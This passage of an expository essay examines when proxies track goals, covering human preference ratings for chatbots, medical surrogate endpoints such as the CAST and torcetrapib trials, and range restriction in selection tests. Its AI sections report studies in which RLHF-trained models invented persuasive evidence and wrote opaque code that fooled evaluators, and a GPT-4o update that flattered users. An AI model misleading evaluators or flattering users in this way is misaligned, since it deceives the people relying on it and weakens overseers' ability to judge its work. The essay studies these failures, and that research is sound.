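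A second experiment varied the tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowdworkers again looked for errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors at these rates:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
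| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers found three times as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive answers (24.6 percent, against 12.5 percent in the cautious ones). The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between their two rates could be chance. But the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive answers, far too many to be chance. They were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and their pay implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

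Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, though this may be because better answers sounded more confident. Quality scores rose with length too, until the answers became repetitive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that existing preference data was also biased toward answers that matched the user's views.

Developers had already trained some of Hosking's models on human preferences, so some of these answers came after optimization. But the same models gave both the assertive and the cautious answers, and only the hidden instruction differed. Preference training therefore can't explain why raters trusted one style more.

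### Rater agreement in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report very different levels of agreement. In *TaP* (2025), raters judged 300 pairs of answers as a win for one side or a tie, and agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people to judge answers as RLHF annotators do. They matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Anthropic built that dataset, its researchers and annotators agreed with each other 63 percent of the time.

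Two raters may disagree because their tastes differ, so a rater who contradicts their own earlier choice tells us more. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters returned after three days and judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of cases, though with only 75 comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 79 percent. Agreement was low where they had first called an answer only "slightly better", and the researchers left those judgments out of their later tests.

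Ignoring ties, an agreement rate of 68 percent has at least two explanations. Raters may lean toward one answer in every pair and pick it 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they may all firmly prefer the same answer in 36 percent of the pairs and choose at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Every choice contains some information about what raters prefer in the first case, but most choices contain none in the second.

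### Whether a rating records a preference at all

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) base an argument on this difference between a weak preference and no preference. Researchers have worked hard on how to combine the judgments of raters who disagree, but Ghafouri and colleagues think the field should first establish validity by asking whether those judgments are preferences.

They sort responses into four categories. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. The political scientist Philip Converse documented these in 1964, when he found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change it. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as when a rater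 misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across wordings, and to predict what the person chooses.

Ghafouri and colleagues would count only genuine preferences fully as training data. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and fix the task where it causes artifacts. They argue that a more elaborate statistical model of noise can't replace sorting responses into these categories, because it would treat a response that contains no information as a noisier version of one that does.

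Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

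These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also relied partly on the kind of content. All 25 non-attitudes concerned pleasantries or questions of fact, and none of the four cases about contested values was classified as one. If this small sample is representative, raters who waver on value judgments have views but weigh their reasons differently on different occasions.

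The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests are. One of the researchers identified three pairs of requests for the same thing in different words, and 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control system while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

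Averaging over raters removed this instability in some cases but not in others. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2 percent of raters gave the two scores more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Unless those two requests actually differ in harm, the wording shifted raters' scores in the same direction, so adding more raters would not remove the difference.

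Non-attitudes are less of a problem for a reward model if they only produce random choices. Suppose half of all raters choose at random and 80 percent of the rest choose answer A over answer B. A then wins 65 percent of the time, and the difference between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but A still ranks first. Reactions that raters share to wording, length or confidence are worse because they can put the wrong answer first.

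Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Here, however, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across *different* requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates harmless questions about weapons from dangerous ones would count as inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the majority verdict, but not that the remaining raters were better. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

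Wu tested whether raters remember what they chose. Raters picked an answer, then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Raters noticed only 9 percent of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected, in one case an answer that called Lucifer a planet. This makes raters' written explanations weak evidence of why they chose. It doesn't show that the choices in the other 91 percent were arbitrary, because a person can have a good reason for choosing between two unfamiliar texts and still fail to recognize the chosen one a moment later.

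In a separate experiment, Wu showed what a reward model learns from choices that carry no information. He randomly swapped half of the labels in HH-RLHF, trained a reward model on the result, and used it to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. According to a reward model trained on the original labels, these picks were no better than random ones. The scores from the model trained on swapped labels still rose as it had more answers to choose from, which gave a false sign of progress. Those scores had also become more strongly correlated with length, so they weren't random.

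### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Most of these defects were present in the ratings before anyone trained a model on them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse people judge a model's answers after it has been trained with RLHF. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. Both groups earned more for accurate judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

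For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward based on users' comparisons of answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they imitated human judgment by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

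| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. On the reading task, the trained models invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators thought of. Evaluators spent about as long, or slightly longer, on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained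 on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

As Wen and colleagues say, the increase in wrong verdicts is a Goodhart failure. But the ratings were a poor measure of correctness even before RLHF. Evaluators on the reading task were already wrong more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. In all three comparisons, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers before RLHF was more than 60 percent of the rate afterward.

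A developer could have discovered this beforehand by comparing a few hundred ratings with the answer key. The pilot study also pointed to the weakness that training would exploit, since evaluators who try only simple inputs will miss programs that fail on hard ones. Nobody could have predicted the size of the later increase from the original ratings, because the more deceptive answers did not exist yet. Both language models were small and from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

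### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

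The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial also measured whether people liked the answers, so it was not an independent check.

Raters' bias toward agreement was foreseeable, since Sharma and colleagues had found it in older preference data two years before. OpenAI could have run the same comparison on its thumbs-up data before using it as a reward. It was harder to foresee how sycophantic the model would become, because that depended on the weight of the new reward and how the other changes interacted with it. OpenAI has not published the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem was in them from the start and how much came from training.

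### Preference, correctness and helpfulness

Human preference ratings are a valid but noisy measure of what people prefer when they give the rating, and are most reliable when one answer is clearly better. If that immediate preference is the goal, an answer that people like because it is long or confident meets it. Even Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Ratings are a weaker guide to what people would choose next week or after some thought, since the only retest described here found 68 percent agreement after three days. GPT-4o's users could approve of individual replies and still not want an assistant that always agreed with them.

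How well a rating measures correctness depends on whether the rater can check the answer in the time available. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, which is obvious at a glance, but 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. Before training, Wen and colleagues' programmers, who could run the code, also made fewer mistakes than the readers did, although the tasks differ in other ways. Ratings can therefore be a reasonable proxy for correctness when answers are easy to check. When answers are hard to check, a confident tone can hide errors, and these are the cases where developers most need human judgment.

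Helpfulness is the hardest of the three to assess, partly because raters use the word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could give the same response the same rating every time, so a retest would not reveal that they were measuring different things.

Experts don't provide a simple standard either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), laypeople and two experts rated 60 answers to people seeking emotional support on how much they soothed the person, reframed the situation or endorsed the person's views. Agreement was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with each other at 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing, while the lay and expert averages agreed at only 0.53 and 0.51. On endorsement, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40,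 about the same as they did with laypeople. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts who each made 1,050 judgments mostly agreed, but the paper still recommends against treating expert labels as the truth.

A better criterion would be whether the answer helped someone do what they were trying to do. One request in Hosking's study was for a sloe gin recipe. A rater can see whether a recipe is clear and complete, but would have to make the gin to know whether it works. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so their ratings mainly measure whether it *seemed* helpful. To find out how closely that tracks actual helpfulness, researchers would have to follow users after they read the answer and compare the ratings with what happened.

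## Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often follow people long enough to learn whether an intervention helped them, which chatbot researchers rarely do. Ideally, a trial of a new drug records events that patients notice and want to avoid, such as heart attacks, blindness or death. These can take years to appear, so many trials instead use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or physical sign that stands in for the outcome. For example, blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks, and tumor shrinkage for survival with cancer.

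Using a surrogate endpoint can make a trial much smaller. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. A trial that counted symptoms or deaths could have needed more than 50,000 men, and counting cancers found by biopsy cut the number to about a third. But most of these cancers never cause symptoms, so finasteride could reduce positive biopsies without making anyone healthier. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) adds that many things besides the drug affect how patients feel or how long they live, which dilutes the drug's effect on these outcomes.

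### Two drugs that improved the surrogate and raised mortality

After a heart attack, many people have premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets report that such arrhythmias are associated with almost four times the risk of death from cardiac causes. Doctors hoped that suppressing the beats would prevent some of these deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs that suppressed them (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although no trial had measured their effect on mortality.

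The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing premature beats reduced deaths. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says it recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned only those whose beats a drug suppressed to that drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in everyone assigned to a drug before the comparison began. After an average of 10 months, NEJM Clinician (1991) reports, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. In the first two weeks of a second trial, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac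 arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

Doctors could easily have missed this without a placebo group. The CAST investigators later found that patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about 40 percent less risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The patients who responded had probably been at lower risk to begin with, but anyone who compared only these two groups might have credited the drugs for the difference.

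The second case concerns HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol. Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007) note in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* that people with more of it have less cardiovascular disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) tested whether torcetrapib would also prevent major cardiovascular events. They recruited 15,067 people at high risk, all of whom took the statin atorvastatin. About half also took torcetrapib, and the rest took a placebo.

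Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72 percent within a year, according to NEJM Clinician. The investigators planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days. At a monthly review on December 1, 2006, the trial's safety board had counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib (roughly 1.1 percent of that group) and 51 without it (roughly 0.7 percent), according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006).

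The cause of the extra deaths is still uncertain. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger increases had lower mortality than those with smaller ones. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a hormone the drug increased, and the blocking of CETP itself.

Genetic evidence helps separate the effect of HDL from the drug's other effects. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that raises HDL and little else is somewhat like running a lifelong randomized trial. In 2012, the geneticist Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied such a variant in about 21,000 people who had had heart attacks and 95,000 who had not. If the correlation between HDL and heart attacks across patients were causal, carriers would have had about 13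 percent less risk. Their risk was almost the same as non-carriers', with an odds ratio of 0.99 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. Variants that raise LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, did increase the risk. For heart attacks, HDL therefore seems to be mostly a marker of good health, although the confidence interval leaves room for a small benefit from raising it.

### Where a surrogate can sit among the causes

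Fleming and DeMets describe four causal structures in which a surrogate endpoint can correlate with an outcome and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a drug.

- **The surrogate is off the disease's causal path.** The disease affects both the surrogate and the outcome, so changing the surrogate does nothing for the patient. The genetic evidence suggests that HDL is like this.
- **The surrogate captures one path of several.** The drug blocks the path that runs through the surrogate, but the disease continues to do harm by other paths, so patients benefit less than the surrogate suggests.
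- **The drug works by a path that bypasses the surrogate.** In children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, interferon-gamma reduced serious infections by 70 percent. It had no detectable effect on the surrogates, which were bacterial killing and the production of a substance that kills bacteria. A short trial of the surrogates alone would have rejected a good treatment.
- **The drug has effects unrelated to the disease process.** In a review of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent. Total mortality rose by 1 percent.

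Fleming and DeMets usually consider the last explanation the most plausible. It also accounts more easily for harm. If HDL is off the causal path, raising it should make no difference, so the deaths in the torcetrapib trial need a further explanation, such as an unintended effect of the drug. The CAST investigators wrote that the mechanism remained unknown.

Some of these effects are hard to separate from the surrogate itself. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35 percent. Yet the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the women's bones denser but more brittle.

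### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A variable is a surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. To make this checkable, he translated it into two conditions on the death rate λ at time t, where S is the patient's record on the surrogate up to then:

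λ(t | S, treatment) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

The first condition requires that, among patients with the same surrogate record, those on the drug die at the same rate as those on placebo. The surrogate then captures the drug's whole effect on survival. In CAST, this would have required patients on the drugs to die at the same rate as placebo patients with equally few premature beats. The second condition requires that the surrogate carry some information about survival. Most proposed surrogates easily meet the second condition, and the failures come from the first.

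Prentice's example is breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of "advanced" cancer as a surrogate for death from the disease. If the definition of "advanced" is too narrow, some women will die of cancers it misses, and screening may affect how many. If it is too broad, screening may catch some of the advanced cancers earlier than others, so that screened women survive longer after the diagnosis.

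Under his definition, whether a measure is a surrogate also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but it probably won't be in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Smoking history could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking classes, but not in a trial of pills meant to prevent the cancer.

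Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify and that they match Prentice's definition only when the outcomes are yes-or-no. Verification is hard partly because the first condition requires a difference to be zero, and a trial that finds no difference may just be too small to detect one. Meeting the criteria also does not establish that the surrogate causes anything. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that an unmeasured common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can make the analysis misleading, because comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from holding the surrogate fixed by experiment.

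### The surrogate paradox

A drug can improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and still do harm. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, the 2007 article that named this the surrogate paradox, concludes that the signs of the first two relationships do not determine the sign of the third. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Few premature beats | Many premature beats | All patients |
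|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20 of 500 die (4%) | 60 of 500 die (12%) | 80 of 1,000 die (8%) |
| Drug | 90 of 900 die (10%) | 18 of 100 die (18%) | 108 of 1,000 die (10.8%) |

The drug raises the share of patients with few premature beats from 50 to 90 percent. In both groups, patients with few beats have a death rate 8 points lower than the others. If the drug only moved patients from many premature beats to few, it would reduce deaths from 80 to 48. But it also adds 6 points to every patient's risk of death, causing 60 more deaths, for a total of 108.

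The paradox can occur even if the drug acts only through the surrogate. Suppose a drug raises some marker by one unit in 70 patients, who gain nothing from the rise. In the other 30, it lowers the marker by one unit, and each loses a year of life as a result. Across all 100 patients, the drug raises the marker by an average of 0.4 units, and an extra unit of the marker adds an average of 0.3 years of life. Multiplying these averages predicts a gain, but the patients lose 0.3 years on average, because the drug lowers the marker in the only patients whose survival depends on it.

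*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

1. Within each group, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment makes high surrogate values at least as common, whatever cutoff one chooses for "high".
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment do no worse than those without it.

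The invented trial meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because among patients with few beats, 10 percent die on the drug and 4 percent die on placebo. A developer can check the second condition in a short trial. Checking the third directly requires outcomes from patients on the drug, the data a surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Without those data, developers have to assume that the new drug resembles older ones.

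### Association across patients and across trials

Statisticians can use older drugs to test this assumption. They distinguish two kinds of association. The individual-level association shows whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. The trial-level association treats each trial as one data point and shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, by Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, reports the two measures separately for a set of schizophrenia trials.

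The count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, falls as HIV infection worsens, but it has been a poor guide to whether a treatment helps patients. Fleming and DeMets summarize 16 large trials that compared treatments by their effects on CD4 counts and on progression to AIDS or death. The CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials where treatment slowed progression, but also in 6 of the 8 where it did not. Of the 13 trials in which the CD4 count improved, only 7 therefore showed a clinical benefit. In the Concorde trial, which had 1,749 participants without symptoms, starting the drug zidovudine early slowed the fall in CD4 cells, but 95 of those who started early died, compared with 76 of those who waited.

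With effect sizes instead of verdicts, the usual method is to fit a line across past trials:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

The trial-level R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that this line explains, measures how well the surrogate predicts the effect of treatment on the outcome. If it is close to 1, and a new drug resembles the old ones, researchers can predict the drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. Suppose a is −1, b is 0.5, and predictions for a new trial have a margin of error of 1.5, with all effects in percentage points. The whole range of predicted outcome effects is then above zero only if the drug improves the surrogate by more than 5 points. A smaller improvement in the surrogate could be statistically significant and still leave it uncertain whether patients benefit.

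The line must be estimated carefully because each trial measures both effects on the same patients. Even if none of the drugs works, the treatment group may by chance have healthier patients, which makes both the surrogate and the outcome look better, or sicker patients, which makes both look worse. Small trials can therefore show a trial-level association that only reflects the individual-level one. Better methods model the two levels together and account for the correlated errors, but they also need many trials, preferably of different treatments.

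*Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, contrasts the use of trial-level associations with a method that combines a drug's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome. Cancer researchers mostly use trial-level associations, while the second method has become common in vaccine development. The second method can work with fewer trials, but it can fail when effects differ between people, as in the example of the 70 and 30 patients.

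### Prediction and intervention

CAST at first looks like a causal Goodhart failure, where someone acts on a proxy instead of selecting by it. Premature beats were associated with a higher risk of death, and the trouble began when doctors used drugs to suppress them. Garrabrant's test supports this reading, since a doctor who selected patients with few premature beats, without treating anyone, should still find people with better prospects. Torcetrapib also fits this description, with HDL as the proxy.

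But it is hard to find a relationship here that held and then collapsed. Drug developers were relying on the assumption that suppressing premature beats with these drugs would lower mortality. No trial had shown this before CAST, and CAST is strong evidence that it was false for the patients studied. There is no sign that encainide had saved such patients' lives earlier. On this reading, the count of premature beats was, from the start, an invalid proxy for the drugs' effect on mortality.

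The correlation across patients can persist even when the drug is killing people. In the invented trial, combining the two groups gives a death rate of 7.9 percent among patients with few premature beats and 13 percent among those with many. *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) found that mortality in the real trial also rose with the frequency of premature beats among patients on the drugs. It found no such relation among patients on placebo, but with only 26 events in a highly selected group, it could easily have missed one.

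The two readings differ because they are based on different uses of the same measurement. An insurer wants to predict who will die. If it set its prices from the placebo group in the invented trial, it would expect 4 percent of customers with few beats to die. Once half of its customers take the drug, that death rate rises to 7.9 percent, and the gap in death rates between customers with low and high counts shrinks from 8 points to about 5. The insurer's proxy worked at first, but other people's interventions made it less predictive, which is at least a partial Goodhart failure. The developer wanted to know what would happen if a drug suppressed the beats, and for that purpose the proxy was misleading from the start.

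So the question "Did this proxy ever track its goal?" has no answer until someone specifies what the proxy was for. Sorted this way, the cases look like this:

| Surrogate | For predicting outcomes | For judging treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Premature beats | Valid in earlier studies of heart-attack survivors | Invalid from the start for encainide and flecainide |
| HDL cholesterol | Valid | Invalid for torcetrapib, and doubtful for any drug that only raises HDL |
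| Bone density | Valid for fracture risk | Invalid for sodium fluoride at the dose tested |
| CD4 count | Valid | Weak across the 16 trials |
| Total cholesterol | Valid for cardiovascular deaths | Depends on the treatment |

Cholesterol is the least clear-cut case. Older treatments lowered it by an average of 10 percent and did not reduce total mortality, but simvastatin lowered it by 25 percent and reduced total mortality by 30 percent. Even for the older treatments, cholesterol was a reasonable proxy for coronary deaths, though not for total mortality.

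A Goodhart failure can happen in medicine across a series of drugs, even if any failure of a single drug counts as initial invalidity because the drug has its effects from the first dose. Suppose the first drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. Regulators begin to approve drugs for lowering blood pressure alone, and companies search for compounds that do this, some of which prevent no strokes. This search would weaken the trial-level association. The chemists who optimize binding affinity face a similar risk.

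Fleming and DeMets raised a similar concern in 1996. Two newer classes of drugs, calcium channel blockers and ACE inhibitors, then made up nearly half of treatment for high blood pressure, although no completed trial had shown that they prevented heart attacks or deaths in people treated only for that condition. Later trials found that both classes do prevent cardiovascular events, so blood pressure seems to have remained a valid surrogate even as drugs were selected for lowering it. Detecting that a surrogate had stopped tracking outcomes would take outcome trials of both early and late drugs, and such trials become rarer once regulators accept the surrogate.

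The classification affects what doctors should do. After CAST, they could reasonably keep using premature beats to identify patients who need closer attention, but stop treating suppression of those beats as evidence that a drug works. A smaller dose would not obviously help, because nothing in the trial suggests that a little suppression saves lives. This conclusion applies only to certain drugs and patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended CAST's findings from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

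### How regulators use surrogates now

The FDA grants ordinary approval based on a surrogate only if it considers the surrogate validated, as it does blood pressure. For serious conditions, it can also grant accelerated approval, which requires a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails. The FDA's public table of surrogates lists the disease, patients and drug mechanism for each entry, which is close to Prentice's view that a surrogate is specific to particular treatments.

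Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency proposed that "under way" should generally mean that the trial has started enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date. These rules shorten the time patients spend taking a drug supported only by a weak surrogate, but they do not make the surrogate itself any better.

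Statisticians have also developed more direct checks for the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that researchers can test with observed data alone. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes later work that bounds the share of individuals for whom a favorable surrogate could hide harm. Other work from 2025 examines how far a new study can differ from earlier ones before the paradox becomes possible. The 2026 paper's own method checks whether a surrogate learned from data by an algorithm still points in the same direction as the treatment's effect on the outcome across a specified range of populations. The developer must choose that range, and a drug with an unexpected toxic effect may fall outside it.

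## Validity depends on the range of cases checked

Most claims about proxies don't say which cases they apply to, unlike the entries in the FDA's table of surrogates. Someone who says that height tracks basketball ability is relying on a reference distribution, meaning the cases in which people observed the relation and how frequent each kind of case was. The claim is incomplete until they also say which cases they will use the proxy on.

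A proxy may be valid nowhere, valid only on the reference distribution, or valid wherever people will use it. As a measure of job performance, handwriting copied from a book seems to be valid nowhere. Height is valid across the range that basketball scouts normally see, but it would have misled them about the 8′11″ Robert Wadlow. A mercury thermometer stops working at about −39°C, where mercury freezes, but it is valid wherever a household will use it. A proxy can be useful without working everywhere, as long as its user knows where they will need it.

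A correlation always comes from a particular sample, and it may be lower or higher than the correlation among the cases that matter.

### How a narrow sample hides a relation

Employers can usually compare test scores with performance only for the people they hired, whose scores are all fairly high. This range restriction lowers the correlation. Let ρ be the correlation among all applicants and r the correlation among those hired, and let S and s be the standard deviations of test scores in the two groups. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction:

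ρ = (S/s) × r / √(1 + r² × (S²/s² − 1))

Solving for r gives the correlation that an employer will see:

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²), where u = s/S

If ρ is 0.6 and the scores of the people hired vary only 40 percent as much as those of all applicants, r is 0.24 / 0.835, or about 0.29. Hiring the top tenth has roughly this effect if scores follow a bell curve. r is low because the remaining differences in score are small compared with everything else that affects performance. An employer who sees only r might drop the test even though it still works as well as before.

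The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it selected. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated applicants to a university that admits a fifth of them on the sum of a test score and school grades. The test correlates at 0.57 with later success among all applicants but only 0.37 among those admitted. Selection also creates a correlation of −0.71 between test scores and grades among admitted students, because someone with poor grades gets in only with an excellent test score. Among all applicants, the two are almost unrelated (0.01).

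Le and Schmidt (2006) note that selection nearly always works this way, based on something related to the score rather than the score alone. In such cases, the formula above corrects too little. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their simulation 1,000 times, the formula underestimated the true correlation by 0.10 on average, while three other, more elaborate methods came within 0.01 of it.

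All such corrections extrapolate beyond the observed scores. The formula assumes that one straight line describes the relation at every score and that performance varies equally around it, but data on the people hired cannot show whether that line continues below the cut-off. In one study that Zimmermann and colleagues describe, researchers let learner drivers who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway. This gave them outcomes for the whole range, so they could check that a statistical method recovered the full correlation from an artificially restricted part of the data.

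Range restriction does not explain every low correlation. If graphology's correlation of 0.02 came from a group whose scores varied only 40 percent as much as all applicants' scores, correcting for the restriction would raise it only to 0.05.

Comparing AI benchmarks using only the strongest models has the same problem. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) therefore used 15 models of widely differing ability, citing advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten. Even with 15 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero, so a measured correlation as high as 0.5 could be due to chance.

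### How a pooled sample invents one

Suppose half of an employer's applicants are apprentices and half are qualified welders, and all of them take a quiz on trade jargon. Within each group, quiz scores and weld quality are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The apprentices average 0 on both measures and the qualified welders average 2 on both.

In the combined pool, each measure has a variance of 2, half from differences within the groups and half from the gap between their averages. The covariance is 1, all from the gap. The correlation is therefore 1 / √(2 × 2), or 0.5, although it is zero within each group.

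Whether 0.5 is the right figure depends on whom the employer is choosing from. In a mixed pool, the quiz helps to pick out the qualified welders. If the scores follow bell curves, the expected weld quality of an applicant with quiz score m is

2 / (1 + e^(2 − 2m))

This is 1.00 for a quiz score of 1, 1.76 for a score of 2 and 1.96 for a score of 3. It never exceeds 2, the average for qualified welders, because the quiz only provides information about who is qualified. If the employer advertises only to qualified welders, the quiz is useless at every score. The ignored shared cause that Manheim and Garrabrant describe is a continuous version of this example, in which qualification is a matter of degree.

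Pooling groups can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose two groups are the same size, and within each, the proxy and the goal both have a standard deviation of 1 point and their correlation is 0.6. If the group that averages 2 points higher on the proxy averages 2 points lower on the goal, the correlation in the pooled data is −0.2.

### Whether a score means the same thing in different groups

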